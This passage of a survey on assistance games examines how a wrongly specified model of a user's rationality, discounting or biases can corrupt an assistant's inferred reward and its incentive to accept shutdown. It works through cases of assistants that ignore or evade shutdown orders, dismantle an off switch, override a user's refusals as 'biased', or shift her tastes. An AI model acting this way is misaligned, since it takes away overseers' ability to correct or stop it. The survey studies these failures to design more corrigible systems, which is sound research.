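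In the hotel example, the hotels are worth between −40 and 60 by the user's present tastes, and asking her yields 18 on average. Suppose that a month of friendly recommendations adds 20 to the value she places on anything the assistant proposes. The hotels now seem to be worth between −20 and 80, and asking yields 32. By her old tastes, she has become the lenient user who approves anything above −20. In every 100 proposals she accepts 20 hotels that she would once have refused, and her average welfare by those old tastes falls from 18 to 16. As with the advertising campaign in the last section, the assistant would gain by changing her tastes if it gave the new ones enough weight, which here means more than 12.5%. Because Δ is still positive, at 2, the assistant would keep asking her about each hotel, so a record of perfect deference would not reveal that it had changed her tastes.

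A designer could remove this motive by measuring everything against her initial tastes. But her tastes may also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Suppose she becomes choosier and now wants only hotels worth more than 45 by her old tastes. Measured against her old tastes, she is the over-cautious user, so Δ is −2.1 and the assistant books hotels for her without asking.

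## What a slightly wrong model does to the inferred reward and to shutdown

No designer will model the user exactly, because some of her errors won't fit any formula and some of her preferences can't be measured on a single scale. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. If it does, every improvement to the model makes the assistant more reliable. If it doesn't, designers could study carefully how people choose and still build an assistant that pursues the wrong goal and ignores the person trying to stop it.

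### Which errors do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) sets a strict test for an assistant that assumes the wrong rule for how the user chooses. The assistant watches her for as long as it likes and infers a reward that reproduces her behaviour exactly under the assumed rule. The assumption passes if every reward the assistant could infer this way is equivalent to her real one. Two rewards are equivalent under the looser standard if they have the same best policies (complete plans of action), and under the stricter standard if they rank all possible policies in the same order.

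Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model finds the best policy for any user who tries every option occasionally and, in each situation, picks the best one more often than any other. Her errors don't have to become rarer as they become more serious. Under the stricter standard, the model is robust only to a wrong value of β, which fits what Milli and colleagues found for their maximum-likelihood assistant. A model that assumes a perfectly rational user is not robust to any misspecification under either standard.

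The off switch needs the stricter standard, because an assistant that is right only about the user's favourite can't calculate the incentive to defer. Suppose the user values hotel A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, but because of an advertisement she books A half the time, C 30% of the time and B 20%. The assistant correctly infers that A is her favourite but wrongly infers that she prefers C to B, so when A is full it books C, which is worth nothing to her.

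None of the usual models passes even the looser test if it has the wrong discount factor or the wrong world model (what the user expects her actions to lead to). In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would still lead to a similar reward, but they left the question for later work.

### Two percentage points of impatience

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that a slightly wrong model of the user does not guarantee an inferred reward similar to the real one. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two rewards are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits how much the user can lose, relative to the gap between her best and worst outcomes, when the assistant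 optimises the inferred reward instead of the real one.

A wrong β still leaves the distance at 0. But any error in the assumed discount factor or the world model, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5.

For example (the figures are invented), a user can stay at a hotel on credit. The stay is worth 96 to her now, and the bill will cost her 100 a month later. On reflection, she would give next month 97% of the weight of this month, so the bill counts as 97 and the stay is a bad deal by 1 unit. In practice, she is slightly impatient and gives next month 95%, so the stay looks like a good deal by 1 unit, and at β = 1 she books it 73% of the time.

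The assistant knows the size of the bill but not how much she enjoys the stay. It assumes that she gives next month a weight of 97%. From the fact that she books 73% of the time, it infers that the stay is worth 98 to her. This estimate is only about 2% too high, but the error is enough to make the assistant recommend a stay that leaves her worse off. Watching her make the same choice again won't correct the error, because the assistant's model already predicts exactly how often she books.

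If the stay and the bill were ten times as large, her loss would be too. Longer delays compound the error. With a monthly discount factor of 95%, a cost 50 months away counts for 8% of its size, and with 97% it counts for 22%.

Skalse and Abate's proof uses the same mechanism. They consider a journey that goes either straight to its end or through a middle stop. If the reward for the first leg of the detour rises by some amount and the reward for the second leg falls by slightly more, a traveller with one particular discount factor won't change her behaviour. For a traveller with any other discount factor, the value of the detour changes by the difference between the two factors times the amount taken from the second leg. Since that amount can be as large as we like, even a tiny difference between the factors can reverse which route is better.

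Errors in the world model have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid with a slippery surface, where steering right moves the traveller straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. Suppose one traveller gains 1 point for any move to the right, straight or diagonal. Another loses 1 point for moving straight right but gains 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. If their rewards for moving left mirror these, the two steer identically on the slippery surface. On firm ground, where steering right always leads straight right, they want to go in opposite directions. An assistant that learned from one of them on the slippery surface could therefore steer her the wrong way on firm ground.

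Skalse and Abate also prove a result about small errors in behaviour itself, which could come from limited data or from a quirk the model leaves out. A user who very slightly prefers hotel A might book it 50.1% of the time, and one who very slightly prefers B might book A 49.9% of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same but their rewards are opposites, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Neither user has much to lose, but Skalse and Abate point out that excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can be large and still hardly favour one choice over another, as with the credit user, who has 96 on one side and almost as much on the other.

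These theorems describe the worst case. A single pair of badly matched rewards breaks the guarantee, even if the assistant would infer most users' rewards well. Skalse and Abate accept this, and suggest that designers who know which rewards are likely could repeat the analysis on those alone. But errors in the discount factor are not rare. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate, although most models assume they do.

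### When the error stays in proportion

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure how wrong a model of the user is by comparing its predicted choice probabilities with the real ones in each situation the user meets, using KL divergence, which is 0 if the two agree. They measure the error in the reward as the squared difference between the inferred parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*.

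Hong and colleagues first show that if the user can choose from a continuous range of actions, then for any finite set of observations there is a possible user who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose preferences the assistant would get badly wrong. In their example, the user chooses a number between 0 and 1 and generally prefers low numbers, but greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1. The assistant sees her choose 1 once and infers that she likes high numbers. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the user's deviation from the model has to fall on exactly the actions that the assistant happened to see.

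Their good news is that, under one further condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The condition is that the logarithm of the probability of each choice, as a function of θ, has a single peak and curves downwards at a rate of at least c. With unlimited data, the assistant's model fits the user's choices best at θ̃. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* worsens the fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². The fit at θ̃ can't be better than that of a perfect description of the user's behaviour, so the fit worsens by at most the gap between a perfect description and the assumed model at θ*, which is the KL divergence. Hong and colleagues require the curvature of both the real user and the model, but this version of the argument needs it only of the model, which designers choose and can inspect.

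In the credit case, the model, given the true value of the stay, predicts that the user books 27% of the time, but she actually books 73% of the time, a divergence of 0.46. If θ can lie only between 96 and 98, c is 0.197 and the theorem limits the squared error to 4.7. The actual squared error is 4, so the guarantee holds. The assistant still recommends the wrong thing because the decision depends on a difference of 1 unit and the guarantee allows an error of about 2.

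The same figures explain much of the disagreement between the two pairs of results. The assistant was wrong about the discount factor by two percentage points but about the user's behaviour by 46. Skalse and Abate's theorem on discounting assumes a small error in a parameter, which can produce a large error in behaviour when the delayed amounts are large, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a small error in behaviour. If the bill had been 10, the same impatience would have changed her bookings by at most 5 percentage points and the assistant's estimate of the stay by 0.2.

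The constant c matters too. In a Boltzmann model of a choice between two options at β = 1, the factor 2/c is about 10 if the options never differ by more than 1 unit, and about 300 if they can differ by 5. A user who almost always gets an easy choice right reveals little about how much she cares, so a small error in the model can greatly change the inferred size of her preference. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.97, the bound is 53, far too loose to be useful.

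The curvature condition can also fail in an ordinary task. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where going up is best if a certain reward is low or high, but not in between. Seeing the user go up supports two separate ranges of θ, and a slightly wrong model can move the assistant's estimate from one range to the other.

They tested the idea on simulated users in small grids. Each user could head for a distant goal past dangerous squares or settle for a nearer stop worth less, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some users underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The assistant's model of the users included neither bias. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the users' behaviour differed only slightly from what the model predicted. They found the same in a spacecraft-landing game, with users who misjudged the engines or were still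 learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues also collected play from ten people for the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained one program to imitate all ten and treated it as the true user. They then gave the assistant a series of user models that blended perfect play with the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the share of imitation grew.

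This is encouraging, but the tests were easy in two respects. In each, the assistant had to learn only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. Learning one number leaves little room for the pairs of rewards in Skalse and Abate's proofs, which move value from one step to another without changing behaviour. A household assistant would have to learn much more about its user. The blended models also approached the truth in a straight line, and a designer's successive attempts to model users' psychology better might not.

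Skalse and Abate also object to the measure of error. Two rewards can have almost the same parameters and rank policies in opposite orders, as the credit case shows, and doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing the ranking. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and don't establish whether the curvature condition usually holds. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound where the condition fails risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

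A further experiment suggests that the kind of error matters more than how irrational the user is. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared an assistant that knew which irrationality its simulated users had with one that always assumed Boltzmann noise. The wrong model did far more damage than the differences between irrationalities. In one case, a short-sighted user walked to a small reward because she couldn't see a larger one further off, and the assistant that assumed Boltzmann noise concluded that she valued the two about equally.

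### A sign error and an off switch

Corollary 1 of the Off-Switch Game implies that an assistant that has become certain of a wrong reward has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. Carey examines how this affects shutdown in a series of small games where the user rarely makes a mistake and the fault lies in the assistant's own reward function.

The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 to the user or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the user knows which, so she knows whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of systems, a programming mistake has changed the minus sign to a plus. These assistants calculate that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so they take the risky action regardless of what the user orders or what they learn about θ.

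The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the user loses 50 in each of them, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, she gets 2 in the half of cases where θ is 0 and 1 in the remaining 45%, so the game is worth 1 + 0.45 − 2.5 = −1.05 to her, and she would do better never to turn the assistant on.

Carey then adds a state, before the harm happens, in which the user can order a shutdown worth 0. This doesn't change the outcome. Her order gives the assistant evidence about θ, but the faulty assistant thinks carrying on is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so no order could persuade it to stop.

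The result depends on Carey's figures. If fewer than about 6% of systems had the fault, the game would be worth playing even without a working switch, although each faulty system would do just as much damage. A reversed sign is also a larger mistake than a slightly wrong model. But Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause related problems, and in the credit case a small error in the discount factor reverses the sign of a plan's value.

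Milli and colleagues proposed testing for a wrong model by having the assistant obey for a while and check whether it could have predicted the orders. The test wouldn't catch every fault of this kind. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same name. Whenever the user orders the good action, the assistant records the order under that name, as it predicted, so it passes the test perfectly. Once it starts to act for itself, it always performs the bad action. If the good action were shutting down, the assistant would ignore every later order to stop.

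### Shutdown as a fixed rule

The simplest fix is to make the assistant stop whenever the user orders a shutdown, without calculating whether it should. In Carey's game, the user can then order the safe action and, if the assistant disobeys, order a shutdown. Her payoff is 1 from each sound system and 0 from each faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

She doesn't need to know θ for this. She only has to see that the assistant has disobeyed and order the shutdown. If she did know θ, and ordered the risky action when it was good for her, she would get 1.45. If she fails to order the shutdown in a share e of the cases where she should, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 2.4e, which is still positive until she misses more than 37.5% of them.

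The rule works only where the user can order a shutdown, and an assistant that knows about the rule can plan around it. Carey's assistant believes that its user occasionally makes a random error, so it can't rule out that she will order a shutdown. If a route avoids the state with the switch, the faulty assistant takes it.

One response is to reward the assistant for shutting down. If the reward is large, sound assistants shut themselves down too, and the user gets nothing. *Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward equal to what the assistant would expect from continuing, so that it has no reason to seek or resist a shutdown. The table gives Carey's results for each version.

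| Version of the game | What the faulty assistant does | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| It weighs the shutdown order like any other evidence | carries on | −1.05 at best |
| It must obey the order | stops | 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can avoid the switch | avoids the switch | negative |
| It can avoid the switch, and shutdown earns a large reward | stops, as sound assistants also do | 0 |
| Utility indifference, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | stops | 0.9 |
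| Utility indifference, and avoiding the switch gains it a little | avoids the switch | negative |

Utility indifference assumes nothing about how rational the user is, because the compensating reward depends only on the assistant's own estimates. But any small incentive can sway an indifferent assistant. Carey suggests that it might find a use for the materials in the switch, and even a tiny gain would then lead it to dismantle the switch. He also considers keeping the assistant exactly indifferent and letting the user break the tie. The assistant would then defer whenever shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of letting it make decisions.

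*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) aims to remove this weakness with a safety layer that designers can add to any utility-maximising agent. The layer counteracts the agent's incentive to resist when authorised people change its goals, and gives the agent a reason to protect the layer's main parts. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds. The proof excludes worlds with hostile forces strong enough to break the safety features, and what happens after a successful attack is an open problem. The layer also accepts any change an authorised person makes, including a mistaken one.

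This approach gives up the central idea of assistance games, that the assistant should accept correction because it is trying to satisfy the user's preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents this as an advantage because its method works with any goal. The off-switch result applies only to an agent that already optimises a human's utility, and the paper describes building such an agent as a difficult open problem.

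### Ranking correction above the task

Carey prefers that shutdown depend on one small, verified module that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no reason to disable the module and a slight reason to keep it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design in this spirit. He replaces the single reward with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward the assistant for deferring to the user, keeping the switch usable, saying only true things, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ that are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for failing to defer. For deference the condition is

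α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

where B is the largest gain or loss the task can bring.

The assistant gets +1 on the deference score if it proposes its plan and waits, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off. The score doesn't depend on the user's likely answer, so the assistant waits for her however often she errs and whatever it believes about her. Nayebi points out that this also holds in the partially observable games where a perfectly rational user lost her veto because the assistant knew something she didn't.

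This removes the condition that an assistant must think its user "not too irrational" before it defers to her, but also the benefit of overruling her when she is wrong. In the confident version of the hotel example, her veto lowers the payoff by 1.55 units per hotel if she errs 5% of the time, and by 20 if she answers at random.

An assistant that gives up the option of switching itself off can leave its user worse off. When hotels were worth between −60 and 40 and the lenient user approved everything above −45, an ordinary off-switch assistant dropped the idea instead of asking her. Nayebi's assistant has to propose each hotel, so she loses 2.1 units on average. Nayebi proves more generally that an assistant can accept every correction and still harm its user, or benefit her without accepting any.

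Nayebi adds two conditions from earlier work by Carey and Everitt, which guarantee only that the user doesn't lose on average. Switching off must be worth at least 0 on average, and the user must be vigilant. A vigilant user stops the assistant whenever, given what she can see and what it has told her, she should expect its plan to be worse than switching off. She may also refuse good plans, so an over-cautious user meets this condition, but a lenient one doesn't. In an assistance game, whether the assistant asks the user depends on its beliefs about her, but Nayebi's assistant always asks, so her protection depends on how well she actually judges its plans.

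The vigilance condition takes into account what the assistant has told the user. This could have saved the warehouse operator who didn't know about the collapsing shelf, because a vigilant operator would have stopped the robot if it had reported the broken bracket. But the truthfulness score only penalises false statements, so a robot that says nothing gets a perfect score. Whether it mentions the bracket depends on the task score, which has the lowest priority and is the most likely to contain mistakes.

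Nayebi also considers a system that has learned the five scores imperfectly. The probability that it acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the error in its scores and planning. Skalse and Abate couldn't find this kind of graceful degradation in reward inference. But the error is the largest one over every possible course of events, so a reversed sign in the deference score would make the guarantee useless, as it did in Carey's game. Nayebi's approach has the advantage that people can check far more easily whether an assistant waited than whether it has the right idea of what its user wants. That advantage disappears if an attacker can modify the system, because Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules.

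Nayebi's assistant loses a point for switching itself off even if it can see that its plan would be a disaster. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, on the grounds that it might rightly encourage one when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. It also limits the duty to accept shutdown to specified circumstances, so designers could make an exception for the toddler in the self-driving car. But if the assistant itself judges when the exception applies, a wrong model of its user can again lead it to ignore someone who was right to stop it.

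## Learning the user's biases instead of assuming noise

A fixed shutdown rule limits the damage when an assistant has the wrong model of its user, but it doesn't improve the model. Some researchers have tried to do that by replacing the Boltzmann formula with a description of how this particular user goes wrong. The assistant then has two unknowns. One is her preferences θ, and the other is a set of numbers ψ (psi) that describe her errors, such as how steeply she discounts the future or how quickly she forgets. It updates its beliefs about both from the same behaviour:

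P(θ, ψ | a) ∝ P(a | θ, ψ) × P(θ) × P(ψ)

The Boltzmann model is the special case in which ψ contains only β. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors, so every version of this approach must assume something about one or the other.

### A walk past the donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who is choosing between a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut shops for lunch. One donut shop is close to her starting point and the other is on the way to the cafe. She takes the shortest path towards the cafe and ends up in the second donut shop. Under a noise model, her choice has to be a mistake, because she should have gone to the nearer shop if she wanted donuts and kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

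The bias model assumes that Alice discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d minutes away by 1 + kd. This makes whatever is close look disproportionately attractive. Each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a minute later. To see how this produces Alice's walk, take some invented numbers. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth +10 on arrival and −8 a minute later, and the cafe is worth +5 both times. The donut shops are 2 and 3 minutes from her starting point, and the cafe is 5 minutes away.

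| | Total value, undiscounted | Value to her when she sets out | Value to her at the door of the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 2 | 1.33 | |
| Donut shop on the way | 2 | 0.90 | 6.00 |
| Cafe | 10 | 1.55 | 2.92 |

She sets out for the cafe because it looks best from a distance, but she doesn't foresee that the donuts will look better once she is next to them. If the cafe's value stays evenly split between the two minutes, any total between about 8.6 and 20.6 leads to the same walk. With a lower total she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and with a higher one she would resist the donuts. Under this model, her visit to a donut shop is evidence that she prefers the cafe.

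The two models can also disagree about a longer record. Suppose an assistant sees where a user eats lunch on three days. Twice she passes the donut shop and goes in, and once she takes a longer route that avoids it and eats at the cafe. If the assistant thinks she picks her favourite 90% of the time, the record has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if she prefers donuts and 0.009 if she prefers the cafe, so the assistant is 90% sure that she prefers donuts.

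Now suppose the assistant's model includes temptation. Someone who prefers the cafe goes into the donut shop on 80% of the days when she passes its door, and someone who prefers donuts does so on 90%. On other days, each picks her favourite 90% of the time. The record has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576 if she prefers the cafe and 0.081 if she prefers donuts. The assistant is 88% sure that she prefers the cafe, and would order her a different lunch.

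Given a similar record of two donut lunches and one cafe lunch, Evans and colleagues' model assigned a 59% probability to the character preferring the cafe. Of 50 people shown the same record, 54% agreed. That is weak support, because an even split falls within the reported margin of error of 7 points, which is about one standard error for 50 yes-or-no answers. A clearer result came from 120 people who had first seen evidence that the character liked the cafe. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the two walks.

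Another 71 people saw one of the walks without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than ordinary preferences or false beliefs, such as the character not knowing about the nearer donut shop. The model also ranked temptation below those explanations. An assistant needs to distinguish them because a user who takes a longer route to avoid donuts needs no help, but one who is walking to a noodle shop that has closed needs to be told.

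The people in these experiments judged the behaviour of a programmed character. The experiments therefore show that the model interprets behaviour roughly as onlookers do, but onlookers may share a mistaken view of what people want. Evans and colleagues call finding a better standard than these judgements a priority for further work.

### Learning the pattern of error from data

A designer who assumes a specific bias can choose the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an assistant that assumes the student's only bias is a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft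 so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

They therefore tried to learn the whole pattern of error. Their assistant trains a neural network to reproduce the user's behaviour from a map and a reward. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the output matches what she did on a new map.

This method of learning the user's biases assumes that she plans in the same way in all similar tasks. It also needs one of two further assumptions. The first is that the assistant knows what she wants in some of the tasks, so it can study her errors there. The second is that she is close to optimal, so the assistant can start with a network that imitates a perfect planner and adjust it from there.

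The tests used 14-by-14 grids and 12 simulated users: an optimal one, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each. The table shows the share of the maximum reward an assistant obtained by planning perfectly for the reward it had inferred. The group averages are calculated from the paper's full results.

| What the assistant assumes about the user | Optimal user | Five biased users without noise | Six noisy users |
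|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, computed exactly | 98% | 95% | 48% |
| Perfect planner, imitated by a network | 87% | 86% | 47% |
| Boltzmann user, imitated by a network | 74% | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, wants known in some tasks | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, starts close to optimal | 89% | 87% | 86% |

The learned planners did well with every group, while each fixed assumption failed badly with at least one. But the exact planner did better than the learned ones for the five biased users without noise, although its assumption about them was false. Shah and colleagues conclude that approximating the planner with a network loses more than learning the bias gains. They also suggest that the false assumption does so little harm here because the best plan in these grids is to find the best square and stay there, so a biased user who eventually gets there has revealed most of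 what the assistant needs to know. A user's tastes in hotels would be harder to infer from a few final choices.

When Shah and colleagues dropped the near-optimal starting point and gave the assistant no known rewards either, it obtained only about 3% of the maximum reward. Nearly all of its performance had depended on the assumption that people mostly get what they want. The assumption that people plan alike across tasks is also strong, as they acknowledge, because people use different rules of thumb for different kinds of decision.

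### Biased behaviour that reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* that a correct model of a user's bias can do more than repair the damage the bias does. With such a model, an assistant can learn more about preferences from some biased users than from a rational one.

In one simulation, drivers had to merge into traffic and differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preference. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared a lot about speed, so their driving revealed more about their preference. There were four possible preferences, so identifying one takes two bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers. The assistant got 1.0 bit from watching the three-step driver, 0.8 from the five-step driver and less than 0.01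 from the seven-step driver.

Chan, Critch and Dragan tested several kinds of irrationality, each at many strengths, in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. All but one had some strength at which 30 steps of behaviour identified the reward better than a rational user's behaviour did. The exception was a user who weighs losses more heavily than gains and cares less about each additional unit of either. This comparison uses the most favourable strength of each bias, and extreme strengths often made the inference worse. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks a rational user's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann user's reveals it completely.

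The assistant doesn't need a perfect model of the user to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, it was enough to know what kind of bias the user had, even if the assistant was wrong about its strength. But the assistant needs a precise model to learn more from a biased user than from a rational one. If it wrongly treated the bias as noise, its inference could be worse than if it had ignored the user's behaviour and kept its prior beliefs.

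Chan, Critch and Dragan explain that they simulated their users because experimenters can't choose a real person's bias. To check an inferred preference, experimenters would also need to know the person's real one, which they could learn only by making assumptions about her errors. Every study in this section faces the same difficulty, and none tested its inferences against the known preferences of real people.

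A user's irrationality isn't always informative. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers users who are still learning to act well, and assumes only that they have no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero. Such a user's behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation, but in general nothing about how she ranks the others. An assistant needs that ranking to decide whether to defer. The paper obtains guarantees about the whole reward only under stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann choice. It points out that Boltzmann choice is a strange model of someone with limited abilities, because she would need to know the exact value of every option to choose with the right probabilities.

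### Attention and memory

Other researchers model errors in noticing and remembering instead of errors in choosing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using only some of the objects around her. Keeping each object in mind takes some effort, and she tends to pick the ones that matter most for her route. Her habits also make her notice or overlook certain things. For instance, someone who learned to drive in southern California may pay little attention to ice.

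In a simple driving game, two simulated drivers wanted to avoid ice but tended to overlook it. The one with a moderate tendency drove over the first ice patch on her route and avoided the second. The one with a strong tendency drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

A standard method that infers only preferences cannot represent a driver's failure to notice a patch of ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave such a method the correct rewards for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, then let it add a preference for ice, impatience and random errors to explain 100 drives by an inattentive driver. The inferred driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes never reached the goal. It also used mostly one ice patch, while the original had used two about equally often. An assistant with the attention model could warn the driver about the ice, but one that attributed her route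 to preference would have no reason to do so.

They also simulated 215 drivers with different habits in ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. A neural network controlled the simulated car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Twelve minutes of driving were enough to estimate a driver's habits reliably. In the simple game, though, a habit of overlooking traffic cones was easier to detect than one of overlooking parked cars. Because hitting a parked car is so harmful, the driver's planning usually made her notice it anyway, and the habit seldom showed. An assistant will therefore tend to know least about the lapses that would be most serious.

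Banerjee and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows what the driver wants, and *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) makes the same assumption about a user who forgets. The simulated user sees an object in a maze and has to walk to the place that matches it, but at each step she may forget what she saw. If the chance of forgetting is 40%, she looks at the object for longer before moving on. At 70%, she sometimes turns back to check. After watching 100 steps, the assistant estimated the chance of forgetting to within about one percentage point on average.

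The assistant could then remind the user what she had seen or, at a greater penalty, tell her where to go. It mostly left users alone if their chance of forgetting was 30% or less, reminded those between 30% and 90%, and told those at 90% or more which way to turn. This is sensible, because a person who forgets immediately can't use a reminder. But it means the assistant shifts from informing the user to directing her as its estimate of her memory falls. Little could go wrong in the maze, where the assistant knew the right destination. Outside it, a user who turns back may have changed her mind rather than forgotten something.

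Two papers extend this approach. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses tasks that best reveal how limited a person's planning is, on the grounds that learning rewards alone generally can't reveal this. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences and errors together, but in language models rather than people. A player who contributes little in one of its games may care little about the other players, plan only one step ahead or discount future benefits. The method keeps all of these explanations and weights each by how well it fits.

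### What a bias model does to the off switch

A bias model changes what the assistant learns from the user's orders as well as from ordinary behaviour. Whether this protects the user's veto depends first on what the assistant counts as a mistake. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that people never make mistakes, and that their choices look random only because they know things the observer doesn't.

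Suppose an assistant estimates that a hotel is worth 2 to its user and expects her to refuse it 12% of the time, as the formula predicts at β = 1. If her refusals are mistakes, asking her is worth 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which is less than 2, so the assistant books without asking. If she refuses for good reasons, such as a noisy street that the assistant doesn't know about, asking is worth 2.13, because she stops all the bookings that would be bad for her and no others. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the assistant gives her the chance to refuse only in the second.

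If some of her refusals are mistakes, a more precise model of them can lead the assistant either to override her veto or to respect it again. Suppose one proposal in five is for an unfamiliar kind of hotel. She always refuses these and judges all the others perfectly. One assistant knows how often she is wrong but assumes her errors are random, while the other knows her bias. The table compares the two assistants in both versions of the hotel example.

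| Value of the hotel | Assistant's model of her errors | Hotels it asks about | Average value to her | Bad hotels booked, per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | random | all | 14.4 | 0 |
| −40 to 60 | refuses the unfamiliar | familiar ones | 16.4 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | random | none | 40.0 | 10 |
| −10 to 90 | refuses the unfamiliar | familiar ones | 40.4 | 2 |

Knowing the user's bias raises the average value in both versions. The less confident assistant stops letting her veto a fifth of the proposals. The confident one starts letting her veto four fifths, because it no longer counts her errors about unfamiliar hotels against her judgement of the rest. A bias model is therefore an improvement for an assistant that would otherwise have ignored its user altogether.

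Both results assume that the assistant has identified the bias correctly. Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers usually give each choice the same weight. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead left this judgement to a language model, which estimated how likely each choice was to result from a cognitive bias. They then gave less weight to the choices more likely to be biased.

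One experiment used questions with known answers, designed to bring out errors such as judging "a bank teller who is a feminist" to be more likely than "a bank teller". The human choices were simulated, with three in four favouring the biased answer. On the larger of the two question sets, a chatbot trained with equal weights picked the right answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted weights and 42.4% for the untrained chatbot.

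The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, because it consistently labelled some kinds the wrong way round.

The method uses both the question and the answer the person chose, so her choices keep their full weight when she avoids a common error. But they count for less whenever the judge rates them as wrong. On a probability puzzle, the judge can be checked against the right answer, but there is no right answer to check against when a user is choosing a hotel. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown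 that people are less rational.

They apply the method to training data, but if an assistant applied the same reasoning to live orders, a small adjustment could be enough to stop it deferring. In the confident hotel example, the assistant cancels after a refusal only if a refusal is at least 81 times as likely for a bad hotel as for a good one. A user who errs 1% of the time meets that condition, because she is 99 times as likely to refuse a bad hotel as a good one. If the assistant suspected bias and reduced the weight of her answer from 1 to 0.9, the ratio would fall to 99^0.9, or about 63, and it would book the hotel she had just refused.

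An order to shut down is especially easy to dismiss in this way. People rarely give one, so the assistant will have little direct evidence of how well they judge such situations and will have to extrapolate from their mistakes about lunches and hotels. This assumes that people err in the same way across tasks, which is least plausible in an emergency. Someone who is too wary of new restaurants may be right to be wary of a machine that is behaving strangely. Learning from biased behaviour can also make the problem appear sooner. Milli and colleagues showed that an assistant obeys an error-prone user less as it learns what she wants, and a user whose bias is informative teaches it faster.

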